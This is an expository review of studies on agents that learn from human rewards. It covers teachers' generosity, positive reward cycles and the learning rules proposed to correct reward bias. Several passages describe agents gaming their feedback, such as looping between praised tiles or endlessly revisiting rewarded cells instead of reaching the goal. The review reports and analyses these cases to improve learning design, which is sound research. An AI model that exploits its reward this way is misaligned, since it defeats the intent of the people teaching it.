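A teacher can create a positive cycle without being generous overall. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house without entering a garden. On a grid of nine tiles, the garden filled the four tiles at the bottom right, and a path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner. Each participant watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

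A dog can walk in a loop by going up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left back onto the path. A teacher who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one will reward four of these steps and punish two, so the dog returns to where it started with a net reward of +2. The participants' scores for this loop totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total.

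Yet the teachers didn't favour praise overall. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) includes a longer analysis of the same experiment, in which the scores averaged −0.03. This even balance means that people can create positive cycles without favouring praise in general. It doesn't prove that every score was accurate, since that depends on how many of the 24 steps deserved praise.

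Most participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded dogs for being on the path, whichever way they were walking. This creates an even simpler loop, because a dog can collect praise by going back and forth between two path tiles.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Praise for stepping out of the garden means that the step was correct, and it is just as correct the next time. An agent that tries to maximize its total praise uses the feedback in a way the teacher did not intend.

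The positive cycles don't seem to come from a belief that dogs ignore future rewards, since 35 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The result also didn't depend on mixing physical and verbal feedback. When another 80 people did the task, 36 of 40 created positive cycles with a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so with scolding and praise alone.

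Rating 24 unrelated dogs is an unusual way to teach, so Ho and colleagues also had 37 people train a single dog over eight game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of the feedback, then walked the loop through the garden on the last day. The loop still earned +0.67 on average, but only 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. In a later version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The loop then earned +0.19 on average, which was not significantly different from zero.

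Teachers seem to praise less once a learner is competent, which weakens the loop. But they still praised the correct steps, and Ho and colleagues argue that other positive cycles could have remained. They also point out that a teacher trying to remove loops could easily have made the total reward around each one negative.

The dogs' behaviour in these experiments never depended on the feedback, so people had little chance to notice that their scores were creating a problem. Knox and Stone's robots did respond to their teachers, but 18 of the 24 people whose agents had a discount factor of 0.9 or more still left at least one positive cycle. Six of the seven teachers without a positive cycle were among these 24, so seeing the consequences probably helps, but it clearly isn't enough for most people.

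### Settling for the first passable action

Inflated rewards can also keep an agent from discovering that something better exists, and this affects myopic agents too. Suppose a robot has two possible actions in some state and has tried neither, so its estimates for both are 0. After each score, it moves the estimate for that action halfway towards the score, which is a learning rate of 0.5:

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+0.5\times(\text{score}-\text{old estimate})$$

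The robot happens to try a mediocre action that merits −0.1. Its teacher adds 0.5 and gives +0.4, so the robot's estimate for that action rises from 0 to 0.2, while its estimate for the other action stays at 0. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so the robot repeats the mediocre one. The estimate climbs to 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. The robot never tries the other action, which the same teacher would have rewarded with +0.9. If the teacher had given the merited −0.1, the first estimate would have dropped to −0.05, and the robot would have switched actions at the next opportunity.

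The discount factor plays no part in this example. The teacher adds the same amount to both actions, so the better one remains better. This is consistent with the result for continuing tasks, which concerns the best policy for a given set of rewards and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it. The robot doesn't try the alternative here because the score is higher than its starting estimate. If both estimates had started at 0.5, a score of 0.4 would have lowered the estimate for the action it tried, and the robot would have switched to the other.

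TAMER seems particularly exposed to this because it usually doesn't explore at random. A reward model that generalises from similar situations might help by predicting a high score for the untested action. Random exploration would also help. A robot that chose at random one time in ten would try the neglected action on about one visit in twenty, and a single score of +0.9 would raise its estimate for that action to 0.45, above the estimate for the other action. But the teacher would have to sit through many visits in which nothing improved, and the robot would have to make the same discovery in many states.

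Knox and Stone ran into a version of this problem when they tried to make their continuing-task agent more realistic. Recalculating every value is easy in a grid of 30 cells but impossible in a very large task, and many learning methods mostly update values near the agent's current position. So they built a version of VI-TAMER that simulated 40-step routes from the agent's current position and updated only the values along them. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which had given the best results before.

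The original agent took 93 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time with 22 teachers, while the new one took 272 with 19 teachers. The new agent was also much less likely to reach the goal ten times before training stopped (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone mapped the values that this kind of agent learned and found that cells far from the ones it had visited were often still at 0. Their explanation is that praise had raised the value of the familiar cells, so the agent kept returning to them. Because the agent never got near the goal, the teacher could not praise moves there.

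The new agent also made fewer updates, with a median of 589 per step compared with about 4,800 for the original, which could explain part of the difference. Knox and Stone doubted that update speed was the main cause, because they calculated that even sixteen times as many updates would have extended the new agent's exhaustive search by fewer than two steps.

Making the task continuing no longer clearly helped with the new agent. A third group of 18 people taught it in the episodic version, and the success rate was about the same. Among agents that reached the goal by the shortest route, 4 of 11 relapsed in the continuing version and 7 of 9 in the episodic one, which hints at a difference (p = 0.09). The evidence from mountain car was more encouraging, since an agent that also updated values near its current position did better in the continuing version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards.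 Still, its performance was best at 0.7 and very poor above 0.9.

Knox and Stone then added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was. Without a pit, a teacher can get good results in an episodic task by punishing everything, because the robot takes the shortest way to end the episode. With a pit, the shortest way leads into the pit, which counts as failure. Fifty-nine people took part, divided between the two agents and the two versions of the task, again with a discount factor of 0.99. The original VI-TAMER in the continuing version did best. It clearly beat the same agent in the episodic version, but its lead over the agent with local updates was less certain.

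In the episodic version with the pit, the agent with local updates was more likely than the original agent to reach the goal ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that it planned too poorly to find the positive cycles that trapped the original. An agent with the wrong learning objective may do more of what its teacher wants if it pursues that objective badly.

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025), a student agent chose among five teachers in a grid navigation task. Over 1,250 runs, 93.16% of its selections went to the "conservative" teacher, which gave the lowest reward for reaching the goal. Only 1.49% went to a teacher whose goal reward was 20 times as high. These results might seem to suggest that agents avoid generous teachers.

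The teachers, however, were programs, not people. They had learned to reach the same corner of the grid under different reward schemes, and they advised the student which way to move instead of scoring it. The student chose the teacher with the highest running total of rewards.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | +100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | +10 | −0.01 |
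| Balanced | +10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | +10 | −1.0 |
| Conservative | +5 | −0.05 |

Mesto and Cruz attribute the preference to the student's early failures. While the student rarely reaches the goal, a teacher with small step penalties gives it a better total, so the student chooses that teacher more often and the advantage grows. But this explanation doesn't fit their own reward schemes. The low-penalty teacher has a smaller step penalty than the conservative one and twice the goal reward. Over 100 steps without reaching the goal, the student would lose 1 point with the low-penalty teacher and 5 with the conservative one, so it should have preferred the low-penalty teacher.

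Mesto and Cruz also describe the student as preferring consistency, although its selection rule only adds up rewards, regardless of how much they vary. The teachers had learned from different starting cells and with different amounts of random exploration, so some may have given better advice.

The study is therefore very weak evidence about human generosity. If a student applied the same rule to human teachers and added up the scores they gave it, the result would probably be the opposite. The student would tend to choose the most generous teacher, even if a stricter one gave better advice.

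## Learning rules that avoid or correct reward bias

Designers can't easily make teachers stricter, but they can change how the agent uses the scores. Some learning rules interpret feedback so that the teacher's overall generosity matters less. Others estimate how much the teacher inflates scores and try to remove the excess.

### Policy shaping: feedback as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), introduced a rule called Advise. Under this rule, "right" isn't worth +1 or any other amount. It is evidence that the action the agent just took is the best one in that state. The teacher supposedly knows the best action, but noise sometimes garbles the message, so each label is correct with probability *C*. If Δ is an action's number of "right" labels minus its number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

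$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* at 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give a probability of about 0.94. If only one action in each state can be the best, labels on the other actions count too, and action *a* gets a weight proportional to

$$C^{\Delta_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_j}$$

The agent also learns from the task reward, which gives it a separate estimate of the probability that each action is best. It multiplies the two estimates and chooses its action from the result.

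Inflating a score from +0.2 to +0.5 has no effect on this agent, because both count as "right". The agent also doesn't add up labels over a sequence of steps, so it gains nothing by repeating a praised loop. A teacher's generosity matters only when it turns a "wrong" into a "right", but then the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a generous teacher calls a poor action "right" 60% of the time. Each visit adds 0.2 to Δ on average, so after 50 visits Δ is about 10 and the formula gives a probability above 0.9999. The best action would get "right" labels faster if the agent tried it as often, but an agent that keeps returning to a praised action may not try it. The task reward would then have to correct the mistake.

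Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program to generate every label. Later work tried policy shaping with 26 human teachers. The table compares Advise with *reward shaping*, which converts labels into numbers and adds them to the task reward. It shows the reward collected over 300 games as a share of the maximum, relative to the same learner without a teacher, so 0 means the feedback made no difference.

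| Simulated feedback | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| After every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

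Advise performed best in seven of the eight comparisons. When the labels were barely more accurate than chance, it did about as well as an agent with no teacher, while reward shaping did much worse in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues also saw agents with reward shaping get stuck in loops. In Frogger they had to reduce the reward to stop this, and in Pac-Man the agent went back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased it away.

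Advise had an advantage in these tests because it received the true value of *C*. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent used 0.55, the feedback hardly helped. More importantly for reward bias, the simulated teacher was equally likely to mislabel good and bad actions. A lenient teacher mostly mislabels bad actions as good, and the tests didn't include such a teacher.

### COACH: feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

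MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, build on the relative reading of a score, as a comparison with the agent's current policy. They express it as the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here *V* is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its current policy. A passable action can therefore earn praise when the agent is a beginner but punishment when it is an expert.

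An online experiment supports part of this. People trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to +50, people gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. Ramesh and colleagues would call this a contrast effect and a source of error, while MacGlashan and colleagues consider it useful information about whether the agent is improving.

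The advantage doesn't match these scores exactly. When a dog that always takes the roundabout route takes it again, the advantage is zero because the dog is behaving as usual, but people scored this well below zero. They probably also compared the route with the ideal one.

The learning rule is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It applies to an agent whose policy assigns each action a probability, controlled by adjustable parameters θ. After a score *f*, the parameters change by

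$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where α is the learning rate and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive score makes the agent take the action more often, and a negative one makes it take the action less often.

If a generous teacher adds *b* to every score, the effect of *b* averages out to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\, b\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi(s,a)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

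Suppose a robot lifts the cup 80% of the time and the plate 20% of the time, and its policy computes these probabilities from a preference value for each action. If *b* is 0.3 and we ignore the learning rate, the extra praise raises the preference for the cup by 0.06 whenever the robot lifts the cup, and lowers it by 0.24 whenever it lifts the plate. The robot lifts the cup four times as often, so the changes cancel on average. But over a short session, a generous teacher's praise could still strengthen whichever action the robot happened to try.

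MacGlashan and colleagues then taught a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The robot learned each one in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of the behaviours but not the two that combined simpler skills. A co-author did all the training, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary teachers would fare.

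The TurtleBot also used a different version of the update, which directly changes the preference for the chosen action. In the cup-and-plate example, an extra 0.3 would then raise the preference for the cup by an average of 0.24 per step and the preference for the plate by only 0.06. Most of the increase goes to the action the robot already favours, so the extra 0.3 doesn't seem to cancel out in this version.

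The robot experiments exposed a weakness of TAMER. The trainer gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still. A teacher whose praise becomes weaker over a session could cause the same problem. Under COACH, any positive score, however small, strengthens the action.

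A learning rule converges when it eventually settles on a policy. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original COACH can converge to a poor policy because it leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their example, a slow route gives a reward of about 4 and then 10, while a quick route gives 10 immediately. The quick route is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still take the slow one.

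Their variant, E-COACH, adds discounting and credits each action with all the feedback that follows it in the same attempt. They prove that it converges when teachers' feedback is the task's one-step reward, the advantage, or 1 for the action they want and 0 for any other. In general, the proof guarantees convergence only to a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where small changes in some directions would still improve the policy.

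When a learning rule credits actions with later feedback, inflated scores can again mislead the agent in tasks that end. The proof for scores of 1 and 0 sums an infinite series of ones, so it assumes that the feedback never stops. Suppose the task ends at the goal, γ is 0.9 and the robot is one step away. Finishing earns 1, but stepping back and then taking two correct steps earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. If the teacher gave 0 for correct steps and −1 for wrong ones, the robot would have no reason to step back.

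Shah and colleagues tested E-COACH in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with one-step rewards and had difficulty with advantages. The simulated teachers followed each scheme exactly and did not inflate their feedback.

### Strategy-aware learning: what silence means

Teachers often give no feedback, and what their silence means depends on their habits. If a teacher praises every correct move and ignores mistakes, silence suggests a mistake. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) introduces SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), a learner that takes these habits into account.

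Like Advise, SABL treats feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wants. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an apparently correct action with probability μ⁺, and stays silent about an apparently wrong one with probability μ⁻. The probabilities of silence are then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+}+\varepsilon\mu^{-}$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^{+}+(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}$$

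After each action, SABL uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each candidate action is correct. It learns from silence as well as explicit feedback, using the teacher's error rate (ε) and the probabilities that the teacher stays silent after judging an action correct (μ⁺) or wrong (μ⁻). If ε is 0.05, μ⁺ is 0.1 and μ⁻ is 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one, about six times as high. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information.

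SABL needs the designer to supply μ⁺ and μ⁻. An extended version, I-SABL, infers them during training, starting from situations in which explicit feedback has already made the correct action clear. For each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,(\text{rewards}-\text{punishments})+\beta\,(\text{silences})$$

Here α is a positive weight, and β is negative for a teacher who mostly rewards and positive for one who mostly punishes.

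Loftin and colleagues measured how common these habits are. People taught an animated agent, usually a dog, to run towards the side of the screen an object was coming from. Some were volunteers, including members of online dog-training communities, and a separate group came from Mechanical Turk. The table shows the number of training sessions, grouped by whether people gave explicit feedback more than half the time after correct actions and whether they did so after mistakes.

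| Feedback strategy | What the teacher does | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Rewards correct actions, punishes mistakes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Rewards correct actions, ignores mistakes | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Ignores correct actions, punishes mistakes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Seldom gives feedback | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

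The volunteers' familiarity with dog training probably explains much of the difference, since many dog trainers use only rewards. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. On Mechanical Turk, people's strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and a robot, or between a snake and an arrow. This result gives little support to the idea that affection for the learner makes people avoid punishment.

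These counts complicate the older evidence for reward bias. A reward-focused teacher can give almost only positive scores without overrating any action, so some of the mostly positive totals from Sophie's Kitchen and the TAMER experiments could have come from teachers who ignored mistakes rather than praising them. The volunteers gave explicit feedback of the wrong sign only about 8.5% of the time, and people in the first Mechanical Turk study did so about 3.4% of the time. However, the correct action was obvious in this task, and these rates combine praise for mistakes with punishment for correct actions.

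I-SABL copes well with a teacher who withholds punishment, but it has no such protection against one who rewards mistakes, because it learns only how often a teacher is silent and not how easily that teacher is pleased. In its model, a reward is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. With ε at 0.05, every reward counts 19 to 1 in favour of the action, even if the teacher gives rewards freely.

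In the first volunteer study, SABL learned a completely correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. SABL assumed a balanced teacher in this study and therefore ignored silence, so its advantage came from treating feedback as evidence. In the second study, I-SABL learned a completely correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 26 people in that study finished training at least one agent, and most were experienced dog trainers, whose silences are the most informative.

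In tests with simulated teachers, wrong assumptions about how the teacher gives feedback slowed learning or made it fail. With a reward-focused teacher in a 15-by-15 grid, I-SABL needed about 69 steps to identify the intended policy, while SABL needed about 153 when it assumed a balanced teacher. When SABL assumed a punishment-focused teacher, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after each mistake as approval.

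Neither version allows for a teacher who changes strategy. In about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the teacher kept to one strategy throughout, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier account of the same studies by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, notes that this change often came as the agent improved. People may have started punishing mistakes once they thought the agent should know better.

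### Correcting the scores themselves

A designer can also keep numeric scores and try to remove the bias from them. Watson (2021), in *Bias Adaptive Statistical Inference Learning Agents for Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method called BASIL that treats each score as the sum of two parts:

$$f=u(s,a)+\beta,\qquad \beta\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

Here *u* is the teacher's rough judgment of how useful the action is, and β is a bias that varies from score to score. The agent has to estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of the bias while it learns. A uniformly generous teacher has a positive μ.

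But the scores alone can't separate *u* from μ, so the method needs other information to set the zero point, such as a prior assumption about how useful the actions are.

TAMER only compares actions, but it can still need this correction, because a uniform offset in the teacher's feedback is harmless only if the model can represent it separately. In the original TAMER, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the predicted score is a weighted sum of changes in state features, with no constant term. If a teacher adds 0.3 to all feedback, the model has to fit that 0.3 by changing the feature weights, which can change the ranking of the actions.

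Watson combined BASIL with TAMER and tested it in Tetris, using a program as the teacher and distorting its feedback to varying degrees. BASIL learned quickly under distortions that stopped ordinary TAMER from learning at all. This shows that BASIL can remove the kind of bias it was designed for, but not that people's bias is normally distributed. Watson's later doctoral dissertation, *The BASIL technique* (2023), tested the method on several tasks with both human trainers and a synthetic teacher, and reported some resistance to other kinds of distortion.

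STEADY (Stabilizing Teacher Assessment Dynamics) was developed from measurements of real people. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 people 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the participants rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Participants were not told that the second 100 clips repeated the first 100.

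When people rated clips twice, they gave the same good-or-bad rating for 76.3% of them. On the 0-to-10 scale, they repeated their exact score 25.2% of the time and came within two points 77.7% of the time. A two-point margin covers much of the scale, so the 77.7% figure overstates how consistent the scores were.

The average rating also shifted by more than about 5% of the scale for 74 of the 90 people, with 48 becoming more generous and 26 stricter. The clips were identical, so changes in the robot's performance can't explain the shift. This is some of the clearest evidence that a teacher's generosity can change in either direction.

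STEADY assumes that a person's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the person likes and one for behaviour the person dislikes. It splits the first 20 scores at their average. It then puts each new score into whichever group keeps the two groups further apart, and moves some scores between them to reduce the overlap. The group determines whether the score counts as positive or negative. For a score *f* on the far side of its group from the other one, the strength is

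$$\text{conf}(f)=1+\left|\int_{\mu'}^{\mu}\phi(x)\,dx\right|+\left|\int_{\mu}^{f}\phi(x)\,dx\right|$$

where φ is the distribution of scores in its group, μ is that group's mean and μ′ is the other group's mean. For a score on the near side, the middle term is subtracted, so the score counts for less.

If a generous teacher adds two points to every score, both groups move up by two points and nothing else changes, as long as no scores hit the top of the scale. Drift is harder to deal with, because if a teacher becomes kinder halfway through, the groups still contain the earlier, stricter scores, and this pushes later scores towards the positive group. STEADY also always treats some behaviour as bad, so it would label a robot's lowest-scored moves as negative even once the robot does everything well.

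Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's recorded ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. The total task reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good-or-bad ratings, and 5.12 points higher than those trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted.

Removing generosity probably doesn't explain this improvement. Yu and colleagues also trained agents on scores labelled positive or negative according to whether they were above the person's recent average, which removes most of a constant offset and some drift. Those agents did worst, 6.07 points below STEADY, while agents that used a fixed cut-off of 5 for everyone were 4.99 points below. STEADY's advantage may come from using the strength of the scores, or from smoothing out noise.

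### Comparing instead of scoring

Pairwise comparison seems to avoid the problem entirely. A teacher who thinks that two clips are both wonderful still has to say which one is better. Designers then usually fit a reward model with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring a clip depends on the difference between total rewards:

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1}r-\sum_{\sigma_2}r\right)\right)}$$

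Adding *b* to the reward for every step raises the total reward of two 10-step clips by 10*b* each, so the difference between their totals stays the same. If one clip has 12 steps and the other has 10, the difference changes by 2*b*. If *b* is 0.3, the model would predict that people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal clips about 65% of the time.

Comparing clips of equal length keeps a teacher's generosity out of the reward model but leaves the level of the reward undetermined. A model that predicts 0.3 more for every step fits the comparisons just as well. An agent that adds up those predictions in a task that ends can still fall into a positive cycle, even though no teacher gave inflated feedback.

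In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than by total reward, as this model assumes. In one of their examples, each step has a reward of −1 and both clips last two steps, so both total −2. One clip follows the best route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would presumably choose the better route. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which regret explained people's choices better than total reward did.

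If people compare behavior by regret, the function that designers call a reward model is an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the exact optimal advantage were used as a reward, no loop of actions could earn a total above zero, and the best policy would stay the best.

A learned version will contain errors. Suppose that stepping towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0 and stepping away has one of −1, but the fitted values are 0.6 and −0.4. The difference is still 1, so comparisons of equal-length segments don't reveal the error. But an agent that goes back and forth gets a reward of 0.2 per round trip and can do so indefinitely. Knox and colleagues find that errors change the agent's behaviour only when the best action in some state has a learned value other than 0, and that the effect depends on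 how much reward the most rewarding loop gives. Their experiments used simulated preferences based on regret.

They recommend skipping the summation and taking the action with the highest learned value, as TAMER does. In the example, the agent would then go straight to the goal.

### Choosing a learner that people can teach

Myopic agents may also suit the way people teach. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog was a Q-learning agent that had to learn to walk towards the door from every tile, but it always started on the tile next to the door. A good teacher therefore had to coax it away from the door before teaching it to walk back. Training stopped after 40 steps if the dog hadn't learned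 the task.

Chuang and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher, who knows exactly how the dog learns and can give rewards of any size, can teach every dog in this family equally fast, whatever its discount factor. The perfect teacher needs about 11 steps on average in this task. People did best with dogs that had a low discount factor and a high learning rate, but still fell short of the perfect teacher. Showing people how each possible score would change the dog's internal values helped only weakly. Since far-sighted agents aren't inherently harder to teach, the difficulty seems to come from how people give feedback.

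Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs because they had learned in fewer than 11 steps, the average a perfect teacher needs. This weakens the result a little, because a good teacher with some luck will sometimes be faster than that average. If these quick successes were more common with some discount factors than with others, excluding them would have distorted the comparison.

### Why these rules let a preference through

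Suppose a cup-first teacher trains the table-clearing robot with Advise, labelling the cup "right" twice and the plate "wrong" twice. With *C* at 0.8, the formula then favours the cup by 256 to 1. The task reward can't correct this, because it ranks the two actions equally, and more labels from this teacher would only increase the ratio.

The other rules also pass the preference on to the agent. COACH makes lifting the cup more likely, and SABL treats lifting the cup as correct because it defines "correct" as whatever the teacher wants. BASIL models bias as unrelated to the action, so a steady preference for the cup ends up in its estimate of usefulness. STEADY groups the scores for the plate with those for disliked behaviour. In a pairwise comparison, the teacher always chooses the clip that starts with the cup. These methods deal with the level of a teacher's scores or with what the scores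 mean, but all of them are designed to preserve the teacher's ranking.

Griffith and colleagues had to build such a preference into their games because their formula allows only one best action per state, and some states had several. In those states, they chose one of the best actions for the simulated teacher to call "right" and subtracted 10 points from the task reward for each of the others.

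## How a teacher's strategy gets into an agent

Griffith and colleagues gave their simulated teacher a preference that was visible in its feedback. A human teacher can also pass on a strategy while scoring every action fairly, if the lessons include only the situations that strategy produces or if one of the teacher's habits always coincides with the goal.

### Scores, coverage and coincidence

Suppose a teacher always starts clearing a table with the leftmost object, and the cup is on the left. If the teacher gives the robot +0.7 for lifting the cup first and +0.3 for lifting the plate first, the scores pass the teacher's strategy on to the robot.

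Another teacher would give both actions +0.5 but moves the gripper over the leftmost object before every lesson. The robot therefore never starts with the plate and never gets a score for doing so. A reward model may still predict that score, but no lesson has tested the prediction. Here the teacher's strategy reaches the agent through coverage, meaning which actions the lessons include. Coverage matters most when a teacher demonstrates a task, because the agent then sees only what the teacher does. An agent that learns from scores usually picks its own actions, although it can limit what it tries by settling early on an action that earned praise. Ford's example of the game-playing teacher seems closer to coverage than to biased scoring.

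A third teacher wants the robot to stow cups before plates, because cups break, and always happens to set the cup on the left. Praise for lifting the cup now fits two rules equally well, "start with the cup" and "start with the leftmost object". By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after *n* lessons are

$$\frac{P(\text{cup}\mid\text{lessons})}{P(\text{left}\mid\text{lessons})}=\frac{P(\text{cup})}{P(\text{left})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\text{lesson}_i\mid\text{cup})}{P(\text{lesson}_i\mid\text{left})}$$

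Every factor in the product is 1, so even a thousand such lessons would not change the odds. A single lesson with the cup on the right would shift them toward the cup rule, because praise for lifting the cup would then fit only that rule.

Until it gets such a lesson, the robot chooses based on its prior assumptions. In *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) describe a robot that learned a condition about the left side of a table from people's demonstrations. When two explanations fit all the demonstrations, their system chooses the more specific one, so it can easily turn a coincidence into an extra condition of the task.

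Checking the second and third teachers' scores one by one would reveal nothing wrong. Only the first teacher's preference shows up in the scores, and it is the only one that a task reward can directly outweigh.

### Two routes to the dishwasher

The usual way to combine a task reward *R* with human reward *H* is to add them, with a weight *w* on the teacher's part:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+w\,H(s,a)$$

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) compares this formula, a form of reward shaping, with three other ways of using a teacher's feedback. A different group developed STEADY. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) contains an earlier version of the formula, in which a reward model supplies the teacher's part. Knox and Stone call the task reward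 the "MDP reward".

Suppose the robot is carrying a plate and can reach the dishwasher only by route A, which has 6 steps, or route B, which has 4. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the dishwasher gives +10, with no discounting. From the task reward alone, the total is 4 for route A and 6 for route B.

A teacher who prefers route A gives +0.5 for each step on A and −0.5 for each step on B. Route A is then worth 4 + 3*w* and route B is worth 6 − 2*w*, so the robot takes A, the longer route, once *w* exceeds 0.4. A generous teacher gives +0.5 for each step on either route. A is then worth 4 + 3*w* and B is worth 6 + 2*w*, so the robot takes A only when *w* exceeds 2.

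| Weight *w* | Route A, either teacher | Route B, partisan teacher | Route B, generous teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 12 |

With *w* at 3, both robots take the longer route, A, and an observer who saw only their behaviour might conclude that both teachers preferred it. But the generous teacher has no preference, and that teacher's robot takes route A because it receives more praise on a route with more steps.

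The two biases can be separated using the formula for a biased score. Leaving out merit and noise, let the teacher add *c* to every step, plus *p* on route A and minus *p* on route B. The difference in human reward between the routes is

$$6(c+p)-4(c-p)=2c+10p$$

The robot takes A when *w* times this difference exceeds 2, the amount by which B is better at the task. Preference adds five times as much to the difference as generosity of the same size. If a teacher has *c* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.1, the generosity is three times as large as the preference, but it adds only 0.6 to the difference, while the preference adds 1.0. If the routes had equal lengths, the generosity would cancel out.

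The restriction to two routes also matters, because in this example generosity can look like a preference only if the robot can't loop. When *w* exceeds 2, the generous teacher's praise outweighs the step cost, so the robot gains reward with every step. A robot free to wander would then do even better by never arriving, which is the positive cycle again. The partisan teacher's robot takes the longer route at weights between 0.4 and 2, where wandering still loses reward. Without a step cost, though, the generous teacher's robot would favour A at any weight above zero.

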